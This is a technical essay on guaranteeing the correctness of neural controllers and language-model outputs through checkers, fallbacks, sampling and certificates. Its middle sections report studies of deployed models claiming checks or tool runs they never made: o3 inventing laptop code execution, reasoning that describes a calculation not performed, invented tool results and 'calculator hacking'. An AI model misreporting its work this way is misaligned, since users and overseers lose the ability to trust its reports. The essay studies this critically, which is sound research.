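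Training can't ensure that the error stays below η everywhere, so Hertneck and colleagues tested the trained network from 34,980 random starting states. They counted a run as a success only if the error stayed within η at every step, and 99.87% of runs succeeded. Hoeffding's inequality then gave them 99% confidence that at least 99% of such starts are safe. A direct calculation from the same runs would raise that bound to about 99.8%. A failed run shows only that the error exceeded η, so it may not have broken a limit.

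The network took 3 milliseconds per action and the optimizer took 0.71 seconds, so the network was more than 200 times faster. Preparing and validating the network took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The resulting assurance still holds only on average, and nothing warns the operator when the reactor is in an unsafe state.

The method was harder to apply to a real machine. In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) used it on a robot arm. They trained a network with 11 inputs and about 5 million parameters on roughly 50 million examples. The network took 1 millisecond per action, again about 200 times faster than the optimizer. But its error was small enough at only about 90% of the sampled points, and a run passes only if every point in it does. If a run had ten points and they were independent, about 35% of runs would pass. Nubert and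 colleagues acknowledge that 90% is too low for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs. The only failures they saw in their reported experiments were some commands that exceeded the arm's input limits, which they attribute mainly to measurement noise and a strong feedback setting.

*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) puts the check back into the running system. The network proposes a whole sequence of actions instead of only the next one. A program simulates the sequence with a model of the system and tests whether every state stays within its limits and the last one lies in the safe region. If the sequence passes and does better than the fallback plan on the control objective, the controller carries out its first action. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which is the previous plan with its first action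 removed and a backup action added at the end.

The proof is by induction. The system starts with a safe plan. At each step it either accepts a new plan that has passed the check or keeps the fallback, which is safe because the previous plan was. It therefore always has a safe plan, however bad the network is. The requirement on cost also makes the total fall over time, so the machine eventually reaches its target.

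Hose and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor and a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, flying near a wall.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, network with check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the fallback | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Time for the network | 0.001 ms | 0.065 ms |
| Time for the check | 0.082 ms | 0.146 ms |

In one quadcopter run, the network's plans passed the check for the first 0.6 seconds. The controller then used the fallback for three steps and avoided the wall, which the drone hit when it flew without the check.

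The reactor's high fallback rate has little to do with safety. In 99.9% of those cases the network's plan failed to improve on the cost of the fallback, and in only 0.2% it broke a limit on the reactor's state (a plan can fail for more than one reason). For the quadcopter, 72.5% of rejected plans broke such a limit. The fallback rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a network would be without its check.

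The check took longer than the network in both examples, but together they were still about four orders of magnitude faster than solving the full planning problem. Hose and colleagues say the solver was slow partly because it didn't start from a good initial guess, so a better-tuned solver would narrow the gap. They could check every step and keep most of the speed because simulating one proposed plan takes far less work than searching for the best one.

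The 100% figures come from simulations in which the model was exact. A gust of wind that the model leaves out could still push the quadcopter into the wall, and Hose and colleagues leave handling model errors to future work. The system also needs a safe plan at the start, because the proof starts from one.

### What carries over to language models

All the control systems have exact specifications. A program can check whether two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other or whether a reactor is too hot. Language models have such specifications for arithmetic, formal proofs and some code, but not for most of the questions people ask them.

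The control systems also have few inputs. The reactor's state is two numbers and the quadcopter's is ten, and engineers can choose the range of states they test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, and users decide which ones to send. An exhaustive proof like Bak and Tran's is impractical at that scale. Nubert's experience with 11 inputs suggests that validation by sampling can become difficult at a much smaller scale.

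Hertneck's method doesn't apply to exact arithmetic, where any error makes the answer wrong. It might suit tasks where an approximate answer is good enough, such as estimating a building's heating needs, provided someone can state how large an error is acceptable.

Hose's approach carries over best, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. It needs a check that takes much less computation than finding the answer, and a safe fallback when the check fails. A system that answers questions can withhold an answer, but a language model halfway through moving a company's files can't always stop safely. It would need a plan for finishing or undoing the work, as an aircraft does because it can't stop in midair. As with the aircraft, each action also changes the situation in which the model chooses the next one, so a sequence can end badly even if each action passes a check on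 its own.

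## Deployed models that report checks they did not run

When a separate program checks a controller's plan, the network that proposed the plan cannot affect whether the check runs. A language model may have no such program, yet it can still write that it checked its answer. The model generates that claim just as it generates the answer, and the claim may be false.

Distillation can teach a model to report checks it did not run. Suppose a teacher model with an interpreter ends every solution with "I confirmed this in Python", and a developer trains a student model on only the solutions that passed. The sentence is true in every training example, and the student learns to write it because the loss treats it like any other text. When the student works without the interpreter, the sentence is always false. The student's wrong answers then come with the same assurance as its right ones, which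 may persuade users not to look for mistakes.

Developers can try to keep such sentences out of the training data, as Huang and colleagues did with mentions of SymPy. But language models also train on a lot of text in which people report having run a program, so a student may make such claims even if its teacher never did.

### Code that o3 claimed to have run

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. This version had no tool for running code, but in 71 of the more than 1,000 conversations Transluce generated, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop (Chowdhury, Johnson et al., *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, 2025).

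In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a number and said it had used Python to find it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error, then said it had lost the real prime when it closed the interpreter. A working primality test would have rejected the number.

The 71 conversations are about 7% of the sample of just over 1,000. This percentage doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the investigators searched for odd behaviour and pursued it when they found it, whereas most users never ask a model how it tested a number. The count also covers only claims about a laptop, so it omits other invented actions in the sample.

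In a related task, Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, to carry out a short factoring program by hand on 6,340,427, exactly as written and without skipping steps. If the number is prime, as a comment in the code says, the program has to try 2,517 divisors. A model that gives a short answer and claims to have done this almost certainly has not. They argue that it can be unclear whether an ordinary model making such a claim is hallucinating, trying to please the user or deliberately deceiving them, but that a reasoning model's written reasoning often shows that the deception is intentional.

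### A cosine with no calculation behind it

Written reasoning can also contain the false claim. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it solved an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote out its steps, and the researchers found internal features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64.

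The hard problem required the cosine of a large number. To work this out by hand, a person has to subtract multiples of 2π very precisely until a small number is left. The model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the same research, the written reasoning described using a calculator when the model had guessed.

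When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backward from it, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it. For instance, if the last step multiplies the cosine by 5 and the user expects 4, the model would give the cosine as 0.8. A reader who checks only whether the steps are consistent with each other will find nothing wrong.

Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation even on short prompts, so it may have missed some calculation. The same method did find the intermediate step in the square root example, which makes a missed calculation less likely. These few examples from one model don't show how often this happens.

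The cosine example shows a limit of Halstead and Westover's approach. If a model's reasoning includes a decision to skip steps, that is good evidence that it skipped them, but a description of a calculation is much weaker evidence that the calculation took place.

### Requests for tools that don't exist

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests of how training affects invented tool use. They chose 296 tools, had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each, and removed requests that a model could answer even partly from its own knowledge. In the first test, the user asks for a tool by name and the model has no tools. In the second, the user describes a task and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model can't complete any of these requests and should say so.

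Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, often didn't call the tool it was asked to use. When asked to look up a restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address, it wrote that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

A second model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the responses. It counted a response as a failure if the tested model used a missing tool, claimed to have one, answered the question directly, or tried to write a new tool. The failure rates therefore include some responses that did not falsely report a completed action. Yin and colleagues inspected a sample of the verdicts and agreed with the vast majority, though they give no figure.

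They then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of the Qwen model on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks solved by combining several tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and the other called tools directly. They also tried two remedies on the version that reasoned.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
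|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Same, with an instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, with further training to prefer honest answers | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The model that reasoned also became better at real tool use. Its score on a separate tool-calling test rose from 13.6 to 23.5, while its instruction-following scores fell by less than three points. A developer who looked only at those tests would have thought the model had improved.

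Yin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is the factor most closely associated with the increase, since the two versions had the same data, rewards and settings. But the version that reasoned gained 0.23 in reward and the other only 0.06, so the reasoning version may invent more tools partly because training changed it more. Comparing the two at equal reward would separate this effect from that of written reasoning.

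In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, with no tools and no mention of them. Failures on both tests rose during training. *The Reasoning Trap* plots this increase but does not state its size in the text. The direction is informative because this training gave the model no examples of tool use to copy.

The tests also included students trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. With no tools available, R1 failed 17.6% of the requests, the student built on Qwen failed 74.3%, and the one built on Llama failed 96.3%. The students learned to reason like R1 but not to decline as often. However, they are far smaller than R1, and DeepSeek built them from different versions of Qwen and Llama than the ones Yin and colleagues compare them with. These figures therefore don't measure how much of the failure rate came from distillation.

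Qwen3's thinking mode can be switched on and off, so the same weights can be compared with and without reasoning, which rules out differences in training. Qwen3-8B failed 4.1% of the no-tool requests when it answered directly and 5.4% when it reasoned first, a difference of four requests out of 296 that could easily be chance. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 5.1% and 8.8%. In all eight pairs of models or settings that Yin and colleagues compared, the one with more reasoning failed more often on both tests, though sometimes only slightly. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, failed 1.0% of the no-tool requests in its standard version and 4.4% in its reasoning version. The 90.2% figure therefore describes one small model after one kind of training and isn't typical of large models.

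The test with an irrelevant tool is less convincing than the test with no tools. Its system prompt includes an instruction to call functions "if needed" and an example that ends with a weather report, which may encourage a call. The standard version of Llama 3.1 8B already failed 99.7% of these requests, so its failure rate could hardly increase.

Neither remedy brought the Qwen model back to where it started. The instruction changed the outcome of about eight no-tool requests. The further training used pairs of responses to teach the model to prefer an honest refusal over an invented result when a tool was missing, and to prefer using the tool over refusing when it was available. This lowered failures with no tools from 90.2% to 55.8%, but it also lowered the reward on SynTool from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues describe such a loss of ability as unavoidable, but testing two remedies on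 one model can't establish that.

### Rates in ordinary use

OpenAI can measure how often its models make false claims to real users. In a 2025 post, it said that the most common failures in deployment were simple deceptions, such as pretending to have completed a task, and that GPT-5 had improved on earlier models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give figures for two later OpenAI models. They sampled ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and had a version of GPT-5 grade the last response in each. The grader could also read the model's reasoning.

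| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating a tool's output or inventing results from a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

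About one GPT-5.4 response in 480 misstated or invented a tool's output. That figure comes from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

This rate of 206.8 per 100,000 is hundreds of times lower than the 90.2% in *The Reasoning Trap*, but the two don't conflict. Yin and colleagues count failures among requests that need a missing tool, while Williams and colleagues count them among all responses, including recipes and birthday poems. If, hypothetically, one response in 20 reported a tool's result, about 4% of those reports would be false. To know how far to trust a reported check, a user would need the actual share of responses that report a tool's result.

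Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so their rates leave out some of the uses where false reports could do the most damage. For example, a coding agent that wrongly reports that all tests pass can let a bug into a product.

Grading errors matter when a behaviour is this rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 honest responses would by itself produce a rate of about 100 per 100,000, nearly half the GPT-5.4 figure. OpenAI had validated its graders, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

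The first two rates in the table roughly tripled between the models, too large a change to be chance in samples of this size. The new model may not account for all of the increase. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more across weeks under a single model than between one model and the next, and OpenAI changed its system prompts during these periods. The increase is still a concern because the largest changes tended to come between models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

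### Calculator hacking

OpenAI calls the second behaviour in the table *calculator hacking*. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues describe it as the only significant new form of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. For example, if a user asks what 300 dollars is worth in euros today, a model could recall an old exchange rate, have the browser tool multiply it by 300, and present the result as if it had looked up the rate. The answer would be out of date even though the multiplication was correct.

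Here the model did call a tool, but not for the purpose it implied. The log would include a browser call at the right moment, so an auditor who only counted calls would conclude that the model had searched. The auditor would have to read what the model sent to the browser to find the problem.

OpenAI also tried to predict these rates before releasing a model. It took the opening parts of real conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next response, and graded the results. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that misstated or invented tool results would occur at a rate of 198.2 per 100,000, close to the actual 206.8. For calculator hacking, it predicted 1.7, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. This was the largest error among the 20 behaviours it predicted.

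Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They suspect the cause was the software they used to generate the responses, and they have since changed that software. False claims about tools may be especially hard to predict this way, because they depend on which tools the model has and how those tools respond. The method was better at detecting the behaviour than at measuring it. When the researchers later applied it to GPT-5.1, they found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

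### Possible causes

Chowdhury and colleagues suggested several causes for o3's invented actions. Training may reward right answers and give no credit for admitting that a task is impossible. OpenAI trained o3 to use Python and other tools, so the model may have learned to rely on tools that the tested version lacked. The system also discards the model's reasoning after each reply, so when a user later asks how it found a number, the model has no record to consult and can only write a plausible account.

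Imitation explains some of the details well. Laptops don't appear in an interpreter's log, but programmers mention them, so the laptop probably comes from human writing. Anthropic gives a similar reason for why Claude describes carrying the one when it adds by another method. The model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic.

However, imitating tool records from the latest training can't fully explain invented tools, because they also increased when Yin and colleagues trained a model on word problems without tool records. The model had already learned about tools in earlier training, and the new training may have made it more likely to use what it had learned. None of these studies tested the case most relevant to distillation. Researchers could do this by training two students on the same checked solutions, with every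 statement about checking removed from one set, and counting how often each student claims a check when it has no tool.

The reward explanation fits the word problems better. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of success earns more on average than an honest refusal. Every problem in GSM8K has an answer, and SynTool always supplies the tools a task needs, so training never included a case where refusing was correct. But the two versions trained on SynTool had the same rewards, and one failed 41.4% of the no-tool requests while the other failed 90.2%. The reward must have combined with something else, either the written reasoning or the fact that the second version learned more.

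Missing information about tools probably contributes too. In the no-tool test, the system prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant, and the user then asks for a tool as if it existed, so nothing tells the model that it has none. Telling it to use only the tools provided lowered failures by just 2.7 points, which suggests that missing information wasn't the main cause in that model. This result isn't conclusive, because the example of this prompt in *The Reasoning Trap* begins by telling the model that it has access to a set of tools. Telling the model plainly that it has no tools would be a better test.

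In calculator hacking, the model had a browser and used it, so a missing tool can't explain the behaviour. Rewarding a model for appearing to search could produce it, but Williams and colleagues don't say what the cause was.

The available evidence can't separate these causes for o3. Separating them would require training versions of the model with different rewards, testing each with and without tools, and keeping the earlier reasoning in the conversation for some of the tests. Only OpenAI could do this, because outside researchers can't retrain the model or read its full reasoning.

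## Keeping or restoring a check after distillation

A developer can keep the checker after distilling a model. The student proposes an answer quickly and the tool tests it before release, much as a control program can simulate a network's plan before acting on it. The user then has a guarantee for each answer again, however well the student learned. This saves time only if testing an answer takes much less work than finding one.

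### When checking is cheaper than finding

Factors can be much easier to check than to find. A single multiplication confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97. For suitably chosen numbers of several hundred digits, no published method finds the factors in a reasonable time, but multiplying them is still almost instant. The specification must rule out trivial factors, since 1 × 8,051 passes the same test. Equations, timetables and formal proofs are similar. A program can substitute a solution into its equation, or look for clashes in a timetable, regardless of how the answer was found.

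Plain arithmetic is different because a calculator checks a product exactly by computing it, so the user no longer needs the student's answer. A student can still be useful for deciding what to calculate.

Many answers have no short test. A program can add up the length of a delivery route, but the route alone doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. A summary or a forecast doesn't even have an exact specification to test against.

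Random choices let a program check some results without repeating the work. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To test a claimed product C, the program can pick a random column r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3 million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C passes 20 independent trials less than once in a million times. Those trials take about 6% as many multiplications as computing the product. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this test in the 1970s.

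### Checking every answer

Suppose a search takes 60 seconds to find an answer, a student takes 1 second and is right 90% of the time, and the checker takes 0.1 seconds. If the system runs the search whenever the checker rejects the student's answer, the average time is about 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.1 seconds, more than eight times as fast as the search alone. Every answer delivered has passed the checker, so a less accurate student makes the system slower without making it less reliable.

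The guarantee holds only if an ordinary program, rather than the model, decides the final output, because a model can call a tool and then ignore the result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined the errors of four tool-using models on four difficult datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, in at least 15% of the errors the tool had returned a correct result but the model kept to its own reasoning.

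Output formats are a simple example of enforcement. Software that uses a model's output often needs it in JSON, a text format with named fields. A *schema* lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas did so 93% of the time on the company's benchmark. OpenAI considered this too unreliable for developers and added *constrained decoding*, which raised the figure to 100%.

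Constrained decoding works while the model is writing. A program turns the schema into a grammar and, after each token, works out which tokens could legally come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, an opening brace is legal at the start of an object but not halfway through a field's name. The 100% is a test result like the 93%, but there is also reason to expect it on new questions because the model can't select an illegal token. The output can still be incomplete if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit, and the calling software can detect both.

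Enforcing a schema guarantees only the format of the output. OpenAI warns that the values can still be wrong, for example when the model makes a mistake in a step of an equation. Enforcement can also hide missing information. If a schema requires a delivery date and the customer's message doesn't give one, the model has to make up a date or refuse, unless the developer has allowed an empty value.

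### Remainder tests

A quick partial check can catch most wrong answers without repeating the full calculation. In multiplication, the answer must leave the same remainder after division by 9 as the product of the factors' remainders does. These remainders are easy to find because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9.

The product 4,817 × 6,239 = 30,053,263 can be checked using remainders after division by 9. The digits of each factor add up to 20, which leaves a remainder of 2, and 2 × 2 = 4. The digits of the product add up to 22, which also leaves 4, so the answer passes. A wrong answer passes only if it differs from the right one by a multiple of 9, which happens for about 1 in 9 random errors. A second test uses the alternating sum of the digits to compare remainders after division by 11. Only an error that is a multiple of 99 passes both tests,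 which happens for about 1 in 99 random errors.

Real errors aren't random, though. If a student swaps two neighbouring digits and writes 30,035,263, the error is 18,000, a multiple of 9. Only the second test catches such swaps, and it catches all of them. Swapping digits two places apart gives 30,023,563, which passes both tests because the error is 29,700, or 300 × 99. But the method Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to get the last digit of a sum right and its size wrong, so its errors are multiples of ten. Remainder tests also work for sums, and the smallest such error that passes both is 990.

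Training can also spoil a fixed test, because a student rewarded for passing could learn to write wrong answers with the right remainders. The checker can guard against this by choosing the divisor at random after the student has answered. For products of two eight-digit numbers, any error is below 10¹⁶, so at most five primes above 1,000 can divide it (six would multiply to more than 10¹⁸). There are 1,061 primes between 1,000 and 10,000. If the checker picks one at random, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 5/1,061, or about 0.5%, and two independent picks reduce this to about 1 in 45,000. Unlike the 1 in 99, this limit holds for every wrong answer, including one designed to pass.

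### Checking a random sample

When checking every answer would take too long, a developer can check a random sample. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and checks a random 1%. It will find one error on average, and about 37% of the time it will find none. About 99 wrong answers will still reach users.

Sampling therefore estimates an error rate but doesn't protect individual answers. The estimate is also rough here, because one error in 1,000 checks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 3 to about 560 errors in the 100,000 answers. Sampling is much better at detecting a large change. If an update raised the number of wrong answers from 100 to 2,000, the sample would contain about 20 of them, and the developer would notice. Sampled checks also provide the continuing feedback that Christiano's regret bound requires.

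A service that can wait may check the sample before releasing any of the batch, and release nothing if it finds an error. It would still release a batch with 100 errors 37% of the time, but one with 500 errors less than 1% of the time. This gives the user some assurance about the batch, but still none about a particular answer.

### Calling the tool when the model is unsure

Checking the doubtful answers seems more efficient than checking a random few, but it works only as well as the model can tell which answers are doubtful. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They first ran each model ten times on each problem without tools and counted the calculator as needed if the model failed at least once. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model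 used it.

| Model | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Share of skipped problems that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 54% |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. The smallest Llama model called the calculator less often on problems it answered unreliably than on problems it always got right, so its choices were worse than random. The last column overstates the errors, because a model that fails a problem once in ten attempts will usually get it right without the calculator. The column still shows that a skipped call is a poor indicator of whether the answer is safe.

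The models' internal activity was a better guide to whether they needed the tool than their behaviour was. Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from that activity whether a model needed the calculator, and these worked moderately well on arithmetic for most of the models. Most of the mismatches arose between this internal signal and the action, when the model skipped a call that the signal favoured or made one that it didn't. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that small networks trained on internal activity generally predicted need more accurately than the models' own reports, and made better use of a limited number of calls. A developer could therefore let such a classifier decide when to run the checker, though it will also make mistakes.

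Stronger models can also make bad choices about when to use a tool. In a web-search task from Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself and searched on 32% of the questions. Picking the better of the search and no-search results for each question afterwards gives 0.94. That overstates what better decisions could achieve, because scores vary by chance between runs and this method always keeps the higher one. Search results can also mislead a model in a way that a calculator's output doesn't.

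A model's confidence is a less suitable trigger for a check after some tools than after others. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that search tools make models more overconfident. A search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, while an interpreter reports an error when code fails. A model that has just searched may therefore be less likely to trigger a check when it needs one.

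Prompting a model to make fewer tool calls doesn't solve the problem either. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that when a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was prompted this way, it lost 17.3 points of accuracy per call avoided on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones, so the prompt suppressed the most important calls along with the rest. When Llama 3.1 8B had to reason first, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

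With this option, the per-answer guarantee covers only the answers that the tool checked. If a system skips the check on 800 questions in 1,000 and gets 1% of those wrong, it delivers 8 wrong answers. The serving program can at least use its log to label each answer as checked or unchecked, so users know which ones carry the guarantee.

### Rewards for fewer calls

Some developers train models to call tools less. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of calls, m. Let n be the fewest calls in any correct attempt found so far at the same question. If n is above zero, the factor is

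sin( πm / (m + n) ),

which is 1 when m = n and about 0.87 when the model makes twice as many calls as necessary. If some attempt succeeded without any call, n is 0 and the factor is 1 for no calls and cos( πm / (2m + c) ) otherwise. With c = 3, as in the experiments with code, one call earns about 0.81. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls it took.

Because of the 0.81, a model that maximizes this reward would skip the interpreter on any question it gets right unaided more than 81% of the time, even if calling the interpreter always led to the right answer. Up to 19% of its answers to such a question could then be wrong, which matters to anyone who wants the tool as a check.

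The method, OTC, greatly reduced calls on AIME problems, compared with the same kind of training without the call penalty.

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with OTC | Calls without penalty | Calls with OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
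| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Each drop in accuracy in the table amounts to one problem out of 30 and could be chance. Fang and Sun cite a 14.2% drop in accuracy as evidence against OTC. That figure matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0%. Their own method, AdaTIR, solved only two more of the 2024 problems than its baseline, a gain of 6.6 points, while making 44.4% fewer calls. They allowed one call per problem where OTC allowed three, so the two methods' results aren't directly comparable.

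Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Wang and colleagues also trained search models with the penalty and compared them, question by question, with a model trained without it. On one set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty searched 1.0 times per question instead of 3.3, and its accuracy was 44.6% instead of 44.9%. But on 6.9% of the questions it was wrong and the other model was right, and on 6.5% it was right and the other model was wrong. Two runs of the same method would also disagree on some questions, so the penalty may not have caused all of the losses.

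The target n is another weakness because it comes from the model's own attempts. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that it therefore drifts as the model changes. One lucky success without the tool is enough to set it to zero. A developer can avoid the conflict between making fewer calls and checking answers by penalizing only the calls a model makes while looking for an answer. If the serving program runs the final check itself, that check never counts as one of the model's calls.

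### Answers that come with a certificate

An answer that is hard to check by itself may become easy to check if the model supplies something extra. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, introduced the Self-Proving Models mentioned earlier, which must convince a verifier V of each answer. People write V by hand and prove its properties. For every question x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover P,

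Pr[ V accepts (x, y) after interacting with P ] ≤ s,

where s is the soundness error. This holds even if P has unlimited computing power and has read V's code. If V accepts the model's answers to questions from some distribution with probability β, at least a share β − s of those answers are correct.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The GCD of 252 and 198 is 18, and the certificate is the pair 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier can check this equation and confirm that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore 18, so none can be larger than 18. No valid certificate exists for a wrong answer, so s is zero here.

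| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reward from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, certificates and some of the working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In 1,000 questions, the last model would give about 960 proven answers, 26 right answers without a valid proof and 14 wrong ones. The verifier would reject the last two groups. The model trained on answers alone would make only about 2 mistakes, but nothing would show which answers were wrong. The working consisted of the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the classical method for finding a GCD. The models also proved answers to some questions that needed more steps than the training examples had shown, so they had learned more than the steps they had seen.

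Euclid's algorithm quickly finds both the GCD and the certificate, so this task doesn't need a neural network. Amit and colleagues say the verifier must do less work than an honest prover, because otherwise it could compute the answer itself. Their method also trains a separate model for each task.

*Doubly-efficient* interactive proofs extend the idea to much longer computations. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines them as proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in near-linear time, so the verifier's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input. The user can choose a soundness error of 2^(−σ), and at σ = 40 a wrong claim passes less than once in a trillion attempts. According to Amit and colleagues, the proof by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum mentioned earlier is of this type. It covers all problems that suitable circuits of moderate size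 and very small depth can solve, which are roughly the computations that split well into parallel parts. But a student that reaches its answer by a shortcut saves no work if it then has to do the whole computation to prove the answer.

### Proving the student correct

A developer could also prove that the student obeys a rule, and then run it without a checker. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) does this for small trained network blocks that answer yes-or-no questions about chains of statements. Training succeeded in 23 runs across three language models, and the method proved that each resulting block never answers yes when the right answer is no, for inputs of any length. Lean confirmed nine of these proofs.

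The method also rejected all five blocks from runs in which training had failed. One of them had answered 3,000 random tests correctly, but those tests let it run until it settled. In use, the system reads the answer after a fixed number of loops, and at that point the block was wrong on chains of four or more statements.

These proofs cover only what the block does with the bits it receives. The surrounding language model has to produce those bits from the user's text, and the evidence that it does so correctly is still a measured error rate.
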